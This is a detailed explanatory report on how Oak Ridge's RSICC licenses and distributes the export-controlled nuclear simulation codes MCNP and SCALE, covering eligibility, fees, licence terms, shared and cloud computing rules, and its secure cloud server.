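RSICC's own wording is stricter. Its instructions to people who run shared computers prohibit access for anyone who is a citizen of an unlisted country, unless the Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control has approved that person. The instructions make no exception for Americans, so read literally, they require approval for someone with US and Russian passports. Likewise, the export control agreement's ban on Iranian citizens would exclude an American who is also an Iranian citizen.

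RSICC probably follows the department's definition for most of these people, because it describes eligible customers as "U.S. persons" and citizens of Appendix A countries. In US export law, "U.S. person" usually includes permanent residents. But a dual citizen can't be sure from RSICC's rules. Declaring everything is safest, because RSICC warns that incomplete information about citizenship can delay a request or lead to a denial.

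### Fees and delivery

RSICC provides the software itself for free but charges a "cost recovery fee" for maintaining the archive, supporting customers and doing the background checks that the government requires. The current rates took effect on 1 November 2025. Valentine reported the earlier rates.

| Type of approval | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021–2023 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | $1,000 | $950 | $940 |
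| Extended export control and non-proliferation review | $1,250 | $1,188 | $1,182 |
| Secure cloud server only | $1,823.30 | $1,746 | $1,750 |

If RSICC's fees match its costs, an extended review costs it about $240 more than an ordinary one. The rates have barely changed since 2021. RSICC usually revises them every 1 October, so they may change in October 2026.

Customers pay separately for each version of a package, so an engineer who needs both the current MCNP and an older version, for example to reproduce a past calculation, pays twice. In 2020 RSICC's sponsors told it to recover its full costs from customers they don't support, because they didn't want to subsidise private organisations and the general public. ORNL's *Obtaining the Software* says that none of the money from SCALE licences pays for work on SCALE.

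Several groups pay nothing:

- staff and students in nuclear engineering departments and programmes at US universities
- researchers whose work RSICC's sponsors fund
- Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff whose programme manager approves the request
- people who do criticality safety analyses for the US government
- system administrators who only maintain a computer on which others run the code

Before 2010 all universities paid, and from 2010 only selected nuclear engineering departments were exempt. RSICC extended the exemption to every US nuclear engineering department and programme in January 2013. It still depends on the applicant's field, so a student in a physics department may have to pay for a code that a nuclear engineering student at the same university gets free.

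RSICC now delivers all packages as downloads, through the email address in the customer's registration. Customers who need a disc or USB drive must explain why. The institutional email address matters more than it used to, because whoever controls that mailbox can receive the software. RSICC won't deliver outside the country where the customer's organisation is.

### Three invented applicants

Emily is an American undergraduate who needs MCNP for a laboratory course in her university's nuclear engineering department. She registers with her university email and selects the executable. When the website asks whether this is a student request, she gives her professor's name and email and the course number and description. She also pastes in her professor's paragraph about the experiments the class will simulate. RSICC checks her, her university and the end use. It doesn't need to refer her request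 to NNSA, and she pays nothing. If she later wants the code for a thesis on spacecraft reactors, she has to submit a new request and declare the space application, even though she is American.

Jana, a Czech citizen at an engineering firm in Prague, wants to check the shielding of a building that stores used reactor fuel. The Czech Republic is on the list in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810*, the government's online copy of the rule, and storing used fuel is not one of the sensitive activities. RSICC screens her firm, and if it clears her, she pays $940 and downloads the executable. If she asks for the source code, NNSA has to approve her. If she is also a citizen of a country not on the list, her request goes to NNSA and the fee probably rises to $1,182. If her firm wins a contract at a reprocessing plant, she can't use the code there without a specific authorization.

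Citizens of listed countries aren't all in Jana's position. Appendix A lists Chile only for activities under one agreement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published as INFCIRC/834, so a Chilean engineer with Jana's job might need a specific authorization.

Priya is an Indian citizen on a student visa, working on a doctorate in nuclear engineering at an American university. She wants to calculate how well a radiation detector would pick up neutrons from a container. India is not in Appendix A, so RSICC can't approve her itself, even though she does the same work as American students at her university. It refers her request to NNSA, where officials will use her end-use statement to decide, so a detailed one matters more for her. NNSA can refuse her, allow her a restricted form of access, or approve her only for the secure cloud server.

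RSICC designed the server for people like Priya. Valentine reported in the mid-2010s that it had just over 80 users, most of them foreigners at US universities.

Cloud-only access costs $1,750, but Priya may not have to pay. RSICC's waiver for nuclear engineering departments has no citizenship condition, although RSICC doesn't say explicitly that the waiver covers the server. If she got a green card, her request would be similar to Emily's. An Iranian student with Priya's project would be worse off because of the ban on Iranian citizens.

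### How many copies RSICC sends, and to whom

RSICC sent out 5,027 packages in fiscal 2024, or about 20 per working day. Valentine's quarterly figures for that year add up to 3,029 copies of MCNP and 1,004 of SCALE, together about 80% of the total. Universities received 1,530 packages, or 30%.

Valentine reported only 3,861 packages for fiscal 2023, of which 1,484 went to universities. The quarterly figures for that year add up to 1,682 copies of MCNP. MCNP distribution rose by 80% the next year, while distribution to universities hardly changed. RSICC sent out 1,216 of the fiscal 2024 copies between October and December 2023 alone. Valentine attributes growth in demand partly to new versions. That would explain a sudden rise like this one, since existing users have to request each version separately, so a copy does not necessarily mean a new user.

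Valentine's 2023 slides also contain a table of packages by country "over the past decade". It covers all of RSICC's software, not only MCNP.

| Country | Packages | Country | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44,381 | Switzerland | 213 |
| Canada | 1,746 | Italy | 206 |
| France | 1,211 | Czech Republic | 183 |
| England | 1,072 | Brazil | 170 |
| South Korea | 989 | Austria | 152 |
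| Germany | 694 | South Africa | 150 |
| Sweden | 299 | China | 146 |
| Belgium | 263 | Netherlands | 139 |
| Spain | 258 | Australia | 133 |
| Taiwan | 251 | Poland | 115 |
| Japan | 236 | Finland | 101 |
| Argentina | 222 | | |

The United States accounts for 83% of the packages in the table. The total is about 53,000, but ten years at RSICC's usual rate of about 4,000 a year would give only about 40,000, so the table may cover a longer period or count packages differently. Foreign organisations receive over 27% of MCNP copies, so MCNP seems to go abroad more often than the rest of the collection.

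China is in the table although it isn't in Appendix A. Its 146 packages may be codes that fall under the Commerce Department's rules. In the mid-2010s, Valentine named China among the six countries where most of RSICC's foreign customers lived, counting people who had requested software as well as those who had received it. Yet China ranks only eighteenth among foreign countries for packages. RSICC could have turned down many Chinese requests, which would explain the difference, but it doesn't publish the number of refusals, so the figures can't confirm this.

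### Further checks for MCNP classes

An RSICC licence is not enough to attend the MCNP classes that Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) teaches. LANL's *MCNP6 for Nuclear Safeguards Practitioners* describes a five-day online class in June 2026, with at most 20 places at $900 each. Every applicant must submit a class request form as well as proof of an MCNP licence.

People who aren't US citizens also have to send:

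- an image of a government identity card, passport or green card
- a résumé that accounts for all their jobs and education since they turned 18, with no gaps
- a statement of all their citizenships
- if they were born in a country outside Appendix A, evidence that they are not its citizens or have renounced its citizenship

LANL's Foreign Visits Office normally needs at least 60 days to process citizens of Appendix A countries. It can't process citizens or residents of other countries, so it sends their requests to the Energy Department. Foreigners had to register for the June class by 13 March, 80 days before it began. LANL could still accept Americans in the last two weeks before the class if there was space.

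LANL's checks are stricter than RSICC's. LANL asks for documents where RSICC asks only for a declaration on its registration form, and LANL asks about the applicant's whole adult life instead of their current job. LANL also applies the extra requirements to green card holders.

One reason for the difference may be that Part 810 controls training as well as software, so teaching someone to use MCNP can require permission even if they already have the code. LANL also says that its security process follows Energy Department requirements for foreign nationals. But Oak Ridge announced a lighter requirement for the hands-on tutorials at its online SCALE workshop in June 2026. Participants needed a licence for SCALE 6.3, according to RSICC, and the announcement did not mention identity documents or a résumé. SCALE is under Part 810 too, so the rule alone doesn't explain why a foreign engineer must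 account for every year since the age of 18 to attend an MCNP class.

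## What does the licence allow, and what does it forbid?

Everyone who gets a package from RSICC first accepts two short documents. The single-user licence covers what the person may do with their copy. In the export control agreement, the person makes promises about who they are, where the software will go and what it is for. RSICC also publishes, on its website and in its newsletter, a longer set of rules for shared computers, foreign sites and commercial clouds.

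### The single-user licence

RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code*, a form dated March 2018, covers the executable of version 6.2. Los Alamos posts a copy as an example for people who apply to its classes. The licence is a copyright sublicence. The contractor that ran Los Alamos owned the copyright and let UT-Battelle distribute the code, and UT-Battelle lets each licensee use and modify it on certain conditions.

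The first condition, which contains most of the control, lets only the licensee use the software, only for the end use in their request, and only while they work for the organisation named on the form. The second allows copies only for backup or archiving. The copyright owner reserves all other rights, including the rights to distribute the code and make derivative works. The government and its contractors disclaim liability, so if a bug leads an engineer to design a shield that is too thin, the licence gives her no claim against them.

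The ban on giving the code to someone else follows from the form's first condition and the reserved rights, but no sentence states it plainly. RSICC does state it in the *SINBAD Version 2 Volume 2 Single-User Software License*, which covers a collection of shielding benchmarks. That licence prohibits redistribution and disclosing, selling or renting any part of the package to a third party. Valentine tells customers that their licences forbid them to redistribute the software or variants of it. The difference in wording probably has little legal effect, since a licensee has only the rights that the form grants, but students are more likely to follow a rule that they can find in the text.

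The ban on variants matters mainly to people with the source code. A researcher who adds a feature to MCNP can use her modified version, but she can't post it for others. Input files she writes herself are not part of the package, so the licence doesn't stop her from sharing them, although Part 810 might if they describe a sensitive facility.

The licence is stricter than export law in one respect. It forbids an engineer from copying MCNP for an American colleague in the same office, even though that isn't an export. Five Americans in one research group therefore need five licences. This rule lets RSICC know who has the code.

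The form has no expiry date, no right for RSICC to inspect the licensee's computer, no penalties and no instruction to delete anything.

### One employer and one stated use

RSICC made the link to employer and end use explicit on 1 February 2015. It explained that federal regulators sometimes approve a person for a very specific purpose, or because of where they work, and that such an approval shouldn't carry over to a new job or project. Valentine says the link had always existed but was implicit before then. Earlier customers could hardly be expected to have known that. Even RSICC's current instructions for shared computers differ on this point. Both versions require administrators to check a user's employer, but the one on RSICC's home page mentions the 2015 date and the one in its April newsletter doesn't.

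A licence for one stated use also gives applicants a reason to write broadly. Jana, the invented Czech engineer who wanted to check the shielding of a fuel storage building, would need a new request before using MCNP on a transport cask, unless she had mentioned casks in her first one. RSICC encourages people to describe every use they intend, but someone who lists everything they might do gives the reviewers less information about what they will do. The incentive to write broadly may be why the paragraph that RPI gives its students ends with such a general sentence about reactor research.

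### The export control agreement

The posted RSICC agreement contains three main promises.

1. The licensee will obey US export law with respect to both the software and the documents that come with it, and will not divert them. Valentine's summary for customers is that they may not re-export the software to other locations.
2. The intended use has no direct or indirect connection with weapons of mass destruction, meaning nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or with anything that the Commerce Department prohibits. It also has no connection with military equipment, missiles, spacecraft or satellites, unless the US government sponsors the work without foreign involvement.
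3. The licensee is not on any of the government's lists of barred parties, is not a citizen of a listed country, and has told RSICC the truth on its forms.

The government-sponsorship exception covers military and space work but not weapons of mass destruction.

The third promise is demanding for an ordinary applicant because it refers to seven separate lists, plus the government's consolidated one. Few physicists will read them all, and RSICC does its own screening anyway. The promise is still useful because it puts the responsibility on the licensee, who can't later claim not to have been asked.

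### Does the list of barred countries still hold?

The agreement's ban on companies and citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria dates from 2016, when the Commerce Department still listed Sudan as a country that supports terrorism. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took Sudan off that list after the State Department stopped designating it a sponsor of terrorism (BIS, 2021).

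Syria's position has changed more recently. According to *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, the president ended the comprehensive sanctions on 30 June 2025. On 24 August 2026, the State Department rescinded Syria's designation as a sponsor of terrorism, which dated from 1979. Iran, Cuba and North Korea are still on the list, Watkins (2026) reports in *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*. In late August, Commerce's regulations still had Syria in the same group as those three countries (BIS, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*), although OFAC expects further changes.

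So the agreement is out of date on Sudan and is becoming out of date on Syria. It is also inconsistent, because the ban names five countries while the licensee's promise refers to official lists that change. A Sudanese physicist can truthfully promise that his country is not on Commerce's list of terrorism supporters, but the ban still excludes him because it names Sudan.

Correcting the form would help him only a little. NNSA could then consider requests from citizens of Sudan and Syria, but it could still refuse them because neither country is in Appendix A. RSICC may also have corrected the text that customers accept online without replacing the posted copy.

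### Leaving a job

Suppose Emily, the invented American student, graduates and joins an engineering firm. Her licence ends when she leaves the university, even if she wants to run the same shielding calculations. RSICC tells people who change jobs, retire or no longer need a package to email and say whether they will destroy or return the software. Emily then has to update her registration and submit a new request under the firm's name. Unless one of RSICC's sponsors funds her work, she now pays $940 for a program she previously got free.

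RSICC won't complete the new request until she proves that she has disposed of the old copy. It requires customers who destroy their software to break the DVDs, photograph the pieces with the package name visible, and state that they have removed the software from their computers.

These photographs never proved much, because users install the code from the disc onto a computer and the licence lets them keep backups. A photograph of a broken disc shows only that one copy is gone.

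RSICC now delivers by download, so most new customers have no disc to break. Its home page announces the change but still asks for photographs of broken DVDs. For a downloaded copy, RSICC has only the customer's written statement, which it has no way to check. The statement can remind people to delete the program from an old laptop, and anyone who keeps the code has to lie in writing to get a new licence. Neither the licence nor the agreement mentions a technical measure, such as an expiring key, that would stop the old copy from working.

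The requirement also applies only to people who come back for more software. If Emily becomes a teacher and never contacts RSICC again, nobody asks her for proof. The licence bars her from using the code after she leaves, but the instruction to delete it appears only in RSICC's guidance.

### Shared computers

Precise Monte Carlo calculations take so long that many users run them on a cluster, a group of linked computers that an organisation's staff share. The licence covers one person, but a cluster's administrators can usually open any file on it. RSICC warns licensees that such access, even by IT staff, may count as an export violation.

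Every administrator who could access the code must have a licence for the exact version installed. Valentine explains that some administrators may be ineligible for the software because of their citizenship. An administrator's licence doesn't permit them to run calculations.

RSICC also requires the cluster's administrator to get an electronic copy of every other user's licence before opening an account, and to check that it covers the installed version and names the user's current employer. If the person has changed jobs, the administrator must refuse access until RSICC has issued a new licence. People whom RSICC has approved only for its own secure server can't use any other cluster.

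Users must also be in the same country as the machine unless they have a special licence for international work. Read literally, this stops an American engineer from logging in to her university's cluster while at a conference in Paris. A cluster outside the United States must be in an Appendix A country and can't be at an organisation on the Commerce Department's list of restricted entities.

RSICC recommends that administrators set up accounts and file permissions so that only licensed people can open the program, with protections such as multi-factor authentication. It also recommends that they remove the source code after installation, because some users have licences only for the executable, and make sure that the software doesn't leave the building on discarded hard drives.

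One person at each site must send RSICC a list of the cluster's users by 30 November every year. The list gives each person's name, employer and RSICC customer number, and the packages they can use. RSICC could compare the list with its own records to find users whose licences don't match, but this wouldn't identify anyone the site left off. RSICC doesn't explain in its published guidance what it does with the lists.

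RSICC also tells licensees not to post manuals on the internet. For the current version of MCNP, this rule protects very little because the manual is already public.

### How universities check

RSICC's rules put much of the daily work on universities and laboratories, and their procedures vary.

At the University of Florida, a professor who wants to use MCNP in a class must list every student and supply each one's RSICC authorisation. Under UFIT Research Computing's *MCNP Policies and Procedures*, the class gets no access to the software or to any computing time if the professor doesn't follow the procedure. Texas A&M University's *RSICC Software Requests* requires approvals that refer to Texas A&M, so a new employee can't use a licence from a previous job.

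Some sites accept weaker evidence than a copy of the licence. Customers can use RSICC's website to request an email listing their packages. UFIT Research Computing and Idaho National Laboratory (in the instructions for its clusters) use this email as proof. LANL's *RSICC User Software/Data History* (2023), an example from January 2023, is an ordinary text email that the user forwarded. It includes the person's name, customer number and organisation, but someone could edit the text before forwarding it, so an administrator with doubts would need to ask RSICC.

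Purdue University, in Indiana, has a more centralised system, described in its *RSICC License Request*. Researchers apply to RSICC themselves, then send their licence, export control agreement and approval email to the university's Export Controls Office. Once that office approves the request, IT staff open an account on a server that Purdue keeps for RSICC software. People who know export law check the documents, so an administrator doesn't have to interpret them. Anyone who leaves must tell both RSICC and the Export Controls Office, and the office has the account closed and helps the person dispose of any copies.

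Purdue doesn't allow the software on laptops it owns or on any cloud service that RSICC doesn't host, but it lets licensees install it on their own devices "at your own risk". This permits MCNP on personal laptops, which the university doesn't manage, but not on university laptops, which it could manage. Purdue doesn't explain the rule. It makes sense if the aim is to limit the university's own responsibility, since RSICC's licence is with the individual, but it is backwards as a way to keep the code from spreading.

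### Working in more than one country

An ordinary licence covers the country where the customer lives and works. For international projects, RSICC offers the Single User Multi-Organization licence, whose terms date from July 2018. It still covers only one person, but lets them use the software at approved organisations in other countries.

If Jana's firm worked with a laboratory in France, she would apply for this licence and explain in her end-use statement why she needs access there. She would also name a contact at the laboratory, either the host or the administrator of its computers. The contact must have a licence for the same version directly from RSICC and must agree to the rules for shared computers. RSICC reviews each location separately and can refuse one, which may leave Jana with only the standard licence for her own firm.

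She pays the fee for each location. At current rates, one licence for Prague and one French site would presumably cost her $1,880, and the French contact might have to pay too.

People with any citizenship outside Appendix A can't have this licence, even if NNSA has approved them for the code itself. People located in a country outside Appendix A can't have it either. An Indian engineer at a French company therefore couldn't take part in the arrangement his French colleagues use, although he could still apply for ordinary access case by case.

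### Commercial clouds

RSICC limits which commercial cloud services its customers can use, because a company that rents computing power doesn't know who administers the machines. Its terms, last updated in September 2024, require the service to be physically within US jurisdiction and to meet guidelines consistent with Impact Level 4, a Defense Department security standard for controlled but unclassified information. RSICC notes that US persons administer services at this level.

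Amazon's AWS GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government both qualify, and RSICC says customers have used them. RSICC also mentions Hoonify, the only private server operator in the United States that provides access to MCNP. Hoonify's staff check that every user has an RSICC licence.

The customer's employee who installs the code needs a licence and should remove the source code afterwards. The customer must make sure everyone with access has a licence, and RSICC asks it to keep records and send a list of users every November.

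Only people licensed in the United States can run MCNP on commercial clouds. Jana can run it on her own computer or on an approved Czech cluster, but she can't rent a commercial cloud for it in either country. RSICC's rules are stricter for cloud use than for local copies, since it will let her download the program to a laptop in Prague.

### Which rules depend on the licensee's word

The table compares what stands behind the main duties on a licensee's own computer and on a cluster that follows RSICC's guidance.

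| Duty | Own computer | Shared computer |
|---|---|---|
| Let nobody else use the code | Licensee's word | Accounts and file permissions |
| Use it only while at the named employer | Licensee's word | Administrator checks the licence and can close the account |
| Make no copies except backups | Licensee's word | File permissions keep out unlicensed users |
| Use it only in the approved country | Licensee's word | Administrator must enforce this, by whatever means they choose |
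| Dispose of it on leaving | Written statement, and photographs of any discs | Administrator can close the account |
| Use it only for the stated purpose | Licensee's word | Licensee's word |

Technical barriers exist only on shared computers, and the organisations that run those computers have to build and maintain them. They work best against outsiders and former employees. Closing Emily's account on the university's cluster ends her access there, while a statement about her laptop can't stop her from using a copy on it. But the barriers do little about a dishonest licensee, who usually also has their own copy.

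Neither column lists a barrier that holds users to their stated purpose. An administrator can see that a user is running MCNP, but would have to read the input files and understand the physics to know whether the calculation concerns a hospital wall or a reprocessing plant. RSICC doesn't ask administrators to find out. Somebody can later compare a user's calculations with the stated purpose only on RSICC's own server, where staff copy and keep all input and output, according to FedScoop.

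## What grades of access are there, from source code to a monitored server?

RSICC distributes MCNP and SCALE as source code or an executable, and it lets some people run them only on its own secure cloud server. Everyone can do the same ordinary calculations. The grades differ in whether users can alter or copy the program and whether RSICC can see what they do with it.

| | Source code | Executable | Secure cloud server |
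|---|---|---|---|
| Run ordinary calculations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read and change the program | Yes | No | No |
| Copy the program | Possible, but the licence allows only backups | Possible, but the licence allows only backups | RSICC has tried to make this impossible |
| RSICC keeps the input and output | No | No | Yes |
| After the licence ends | The copy still works | The copy still works | RSICC can close the account |

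### What the source code adds

In the current MCNP release, the source code is a single optional folder. The executables, documents and test problems are the same with or without it, according to the package layout in *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.1 Release Notes* (Rising, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025).

Someone with the executable can change the slab in the photon example, the source of the photons and the quantity to count. Someone with the source code can also change how the program follows each photon, then build a new version and run the developers' tests on it. Withholding the source code does little to hide the physics, because the manual is public. Los Alamos National Laboratory's build guide, *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.1*, is also public and explains how to compile the program. A person without the source code mainly lacks a well-tested program to adapt, and would have to write their own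 or start from another code.

According to Rising and colleagues, people who ask for the source usually want to build a version that runs on many processors at once, using a standard called MPI (Message Passing Interface). Monte Carlo calculations suit this well because each particle's history is independent, so each processor can follow its own share of the particles. This makes a 200-hour calculation practical on a cluster.

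Four of the seven standard executables that Los Alamos now includes in the package are parallel versions. The developers call them "best-effort builds" because each one needs a compatible MPI library on the user's machine, and some clusters will still need the source code. But when an executable works without adjustment, fewer people have a good reason to hold the source. Reviewers can also judge the remaining requests more easily, because the need to run in parallel is now a weaker justification.

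Americans only have to justify a request for the source code, while other people also need NNSA's approval. Los Alamos National Laboratory advises non-US citizens to request the executable to avoid possible delays. The prospect of delay therefore discourages people from requesting the source code, as the approval rule does. Jana, the invented Czech engineer, could probably justify a request for the source code, but if the executable does what she needs, she has no reason to wait for NNSA's approval.

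Source code requires separate approval for MCNP and SCALE, which the Energy Department controls, but not for everything in RSICC's collection. RSICC's May 2015 newsletter announced ECIS-12, a French code for nuclear reactions, and a set of data-processing programs from the International Atomic Energy Agency, both of which included source code as standard.

### One licence for each version

A licence for the executable covers one version of the program. RSICC tells cluster administrators that someone licensed only for MCNP5 should not be able to open MCNP6.1. Similarly, someone licensed for SCALE 6.1 may not use SCALE 6.2 or SCALE 6.0. Valentine explained in 2023 that customers who need an old version should request the current one and name the version they need in a comment.

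Engineers have good reason to want a particular version of MCNP, because results can change between releases. Earlier versions left out one of the two energies a neutron can have after a certain kind of collision when they estimated how much radiation reaches a small detector. The developers had followed advice from 1975 that this would cause no appreciable error. They corrected it in version 6.3.1, and Rising and colleagues expect the largest differences for slow neutrons that scatter off light nuclei. Some old input files also need changes to work in the new version. An engineer who must reproduce an old safety calculation exactly therefore needs the old version.

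Under the rule, anyone who wants a new release from RSICC has to pass the checks again, with their current employer, citizenship and end use. Upgrades therefore have some of the effect of an expiry date. But old copies keep working, so someone who obtained MCNP5 long ago and is content with it may never face a second check.

Security is a less obvious reason for refusing an older version to someone who already has the newest one, which can generally do more. The most likely explanation is record-keeping. If each licence names one version, RSICC can tell which copies exist and who should have them.

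### The data, which anyone can download

Users don't need a licence for the nuclear data. According to Rising and colleagues, the public download includes all the cross-section files that the developers previously distributed with the program. The MCNP installer runs nd_manager, a small program that lists the available libraries, downloads the ones the user wants, and builds the index MCNP uses to find them. RSICC's package still contains some other physics data that the website's format doesn't cover.

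This split works because a cross-section library can't simulate anything by itself.

### Packages with restrictions of their own

RSICC also marks some packages in its catalogue with codes that limit who can have them in any form. RSICC defines six.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 810 | Under the Energy Department's Part 810 |
| FEDC | US government agencies and their contractors only |
| USSO | Distribution within the United States only |
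| USUNV | US universities only |
| RUGA | "Restricted Use Government Authorized" |
| OECD | Restricted, with the conditions in the package's description |

Some of these are stricter than the controls on MCNP. Jana can get MCNP in Prague, but not a package marked USSO. An American engineer at a private company can't get one marked USUNV, even though no export is involved. A limit like that has little to do with weapons and probably reflects conditions that a developer or sponsor set when depositing the code.

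Such conditions can apply without a code in the catalogue. Serpent, the reactor code that students at the University of Illinois request through RSICC, is available only for research, according to Valentine. A company's engineers can't use it for commercial design work, whatever their citizenship.

In limited cases, RSICC may give applicants from outside Appendix A "restricted or cloud access" to MCNP and SCALE. Cloud access means using the secure server. RSICC doesn't define "restricted", but it may mean a copy that the person can use in only one place, since RSICC mentions elsewhere that some approvals are specific to a location and organisation.

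### How the secure cloud server came about

Before the server existed, some people working on ITER, the fusion reactor in France, relied on an older RSICC machine that Valentine called "archaic". They couldn't use it themselves, so they sent their calculations to someone at Oak Ridge, who ran them. Users learned of a mistake in an input file only after that person had run the file, and then had to send a corrected one.

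Valentine told FedScoop that people had talked for some time about putting MCNP and a few other codes on a server. In 2013 he proposed it to NNSA in several white papers. NNSA's non-proliferation office and the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy funded the project in 2014, and his team spent part of that year writing and testing a security plan. The server opened in April 2015.

RSICC announced it as a 12-teraflop system, or 12 trillion calculations per second. About a year later, Valentine gave its capacity as 24 teraflops and said it could easily handle 100 to 200 people at once. It had about 80 approved users at the time, so computing power was not limiting the number of users.

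### What users can and can't do on it

Suppose NNSA approves Priya, the invented Indian doctoral student, only for the server. She writes an input file that describes her neutron detector and the container, just as an American student would, and uploads it. She starts the calculation herself, sees any error message quickly, corrects the file and runs it again. She gets her results without ever having a copy of MCNP. She can't use the copy on her university's cluster either, because RSICC bars people with cloud-only approval from using MCNP on any other machine.

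Several measures are supposed to keep the program from leaving:

- The server has no connection to Oak Ridge's ordinary computers. Valentine described it as "its own island".
- Users can upload only plain text files, and the system blocks anyone who tries to upload something else.
- The server holds executables but no source code.
- RSICC has taken steps to make those executables fail on any other computer, in case someone breaks in and steals them.
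- Staff monitor activity and can trace attempts to get in, by approved users and by others.

The text rule barely restricts MCNP users, because their input files are plain text. It keeps out compiled programs that might copy MCNP or attack the system. Scripts are also text, though, so RSICC must rely on other limits to control what users can run after logging in.

Valentine didn't say what makes the executables fail elsewhere, which is understandable for a security measure, but outsiders have to take his word that it works. Keeping the source code off the server is an important part of this protection, because someone with the source could build a copy without the lock.

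RSICC tells users that it keeps their files. Valentine said that staff can easily review them, but did not say that anyone does so routinely. An MCNP input file is unusually informative because it has to specify the shape and material of everything in the calculation. A physicist could read Priya's file, see that it describes a detector and a container, and compare that with her end-use statement.

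Other cases would be less clear. A file that describes a piece of plutonium metal might come from someone studying a weapon, or from someone repeating a published benchmark experiment, which RSICC accepts as an end use. The reviewer would have to know what the person had permission to do and look at more than one file.

The server keeps users from taking the program, but someone who ran a forbidden calculation would still know the result. The server's records could help investigators find out who ran it, and may deter people who know about them.

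### Who gets in

Nobody applies for the server as such. Under the rules that RSICC published in 2015, a person requests a code in the ordinary way. RSICC screened requests for MCNP6.1, SCALE 6.1 and RELAP5, and passed on those from people who might qualify for the server. A person had to meet three criteria:

1. They come from a country for which an export would need a specific authorization.
2. RSICC would probably refuse them the software or restrict their access to it.
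3. It is in the interest of the US government that they use it.

RSICC automatically considered students, teachers and researchers at US universities for access, along with people collaborating with US organisations. Anyone else needed a request from one of RSICC's sponsors. The government decided every case, and anyone who rejected the server's terms got no access.

Citizens of Appendix A countries could not use the server. Jana, for example, couldn't have used it even if she didn't want to look after a copy or her firm lacked a fast computer. If RSICC still follows this rule, people lose access to the server when their country is added to Appendix A. A Thai student with cloud-only access would have become eligible for a copy instead when the Energy Department added Thailand in 2026.

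Oak Ridge has described the server's purpose in two ways, and this rule settles what it is for. RSICC used the server to admit people it would otherwise have refused, and continued to send copies to everyone who was already eligible for them. The server therefore widened access to MCNP without reducing the number of copies RSICC sends out. *International Secure Platform for Export-Controlled Computing Tools*, an Oak Ridge presentation, had introduced it instead as an alternative to distributing codes that carry a greater risk of diversion, which implied that hosting would replace copies.

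The 80 or so users were about 0.5% of the more than 16,000 active customers that Valentine reported in his *Knowledge Management* paper. The server was still running in December 2024, when Valentine mentioned that it supports international collaborations such as ITER but didn't say how many users it had. It's unclear whether the number of users has grown since 2016, but RSICC still sets a fee for cloud-only access.

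### Was there a need for it?

Edwin Lyman, the critic from the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted evidence of a large gain in health or safety. He also told FedScoop he was "a little skeptical that there's really such a real demand out there" for the server.

Valentine gave examples of the server's uses. Two Russians working with the Energy Department were using it to study the radiation doses that people living in the Chernobyl area received from the disaster. ITER's designers had chosen MCNP, and some of the people who had to deliver parts of the project had no other way to use it. Valentine also wanted to admit Russian specialists in criticality safety. They couldn't get training from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body that runs courses on codes like MCNP, because it accepted only people who already had access to the code. RSICC was planning a workshop with the agency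 for people in this position.

ITER is the best of these examples, because the United States had joined the project and the contributors needed this particular code. They could already run it on the older server, though, so the new one only saved them time and trouble. The Chernobyl study is plainly about health, but Valentine didn't claim that it depended on MCNP, and he acknowledged that the Russians have similar codes.

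Lyman's objection does apply to most of the listed users, who were students, because he had ruled out student projects as a reason. The case for admitting students is mainly about their education. Valentine said the server let them use the code while making sure that nobody diverted it. He recalled that NNSA officials had liked the idea for the same reason, because they wanted people to use the codes for nuclear safety without making the codes easy to get. He also expected RSICC to learn from watching how people used MCNP alongside other programs, and where it did better or worse than those programs.

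How persuasive this is depends on the alternative to the server. The server adds some risk for a modest benefit compared with refusing these people, as Lyman preferred, but it is much safer than giving them copies. The 80 users, whose files RSICC keeps, are probably a small part of the total risk compared with the thousands of copies it can't monitor, even though the government trusts their countries less. That comparison would hardly reassure Lyman, who wanted the code to be less available overall.

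### How Idaho grades access to its reactor codes

Oak Ridge's arrangement isn't the only one possible under the same law. Idaho National Laboratory distributes its own reactor codes through an office called the Nuclear Computational Resource Center (NCRC). They include Sockeye and a version of RELAP, which Valentine named among the codes under Part 810, and BISON, which simulates how nuclear fuel behaves in a reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *NCRC Applications* lists these levels of access:

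- Level 1 users get an account on Idaho's supercomputers, where they can run the executable.
- Level 2 users get an executable for their own workstation or cluster.
- Level 4 users get the source code, but only if they will develop new features and contribute them to the project.

The page doesn't list a Level 3. Idaho's grades resemble Oak Ridge's, but Oak Ridge's server is for people who can't have a copy of the code. Idaho makes running the code on its own machines the first level and doesn't reserve it for particular nationalities. That level also includes supercomputer time, so a user who could have a copy may still prefer it. Idaho's condition for the source code is stricter than RSICC's, since RSICC requires only a good reason.

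Idaho added its middle level of access later. It used to distribute most of these codes as source for users to compile, according to *Simple, Secure, Internet Delivery of MOOSE-based Applications*, a report from the laboratory. MOOSE, the framework on which Idaho builds many of its codes, is open source, and only the reactor programs built on it are restricted. Concern about unauthorised copying led the laboratory to build a system that delivers executables to people who log in securely. In June 2022, Idaho National Laboratory's *NCRC Applications and Remote Access* still described executables for users' own machines as "coming soon".

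*NCRC-Client* (Permann, Miller and Slaughter, 2021) describes the program that handles the downloads. It requires two-factor authentication, so a stolen password isn't enough, and it replaces the discs and archive files that people could pass around. RSICC, by contrast, sends its downloads to the customer's registered email address. Idaho's login protects only the delivery. Once a code is on a user's workstation, copying it is presumably about as easy as copying MCNP, unless Idaho has also tied it to the machine.

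Idaho National Laboratory also requires every recipient to belong to an institution that has a licence for the code, and each person must then request access, according to another Idaho report, *Integration of the NCRC database and other INL databases*. The institutional licence gives Idaho an organisation to hold responsible, whereas RSICC has only the individual and the employer's name on a form. Idaho's *How NCRC Works* puts the usual wait at four to eight weeks.

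Idaho also requires institutions and users to renew their access to the codes periodically. People with supercomputer accounts must renew them every year and submit a short report on their work. RSICC's single-user licence requires neither renewal nor a report.

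## Has the system kept the code from people who are refused it?

Once RSICC has sent out a copy of MCNP, it usually hears about that copy again only if the customer comes back or an investigator calls. There seems to have been no publicly known prosecution over a copy RSICC supplied. But federal investigators have used RSICC's records to look into its customers, and foreign organisations have obtained American nuclear technology improperly. The lack of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence that the code hasn't spread.

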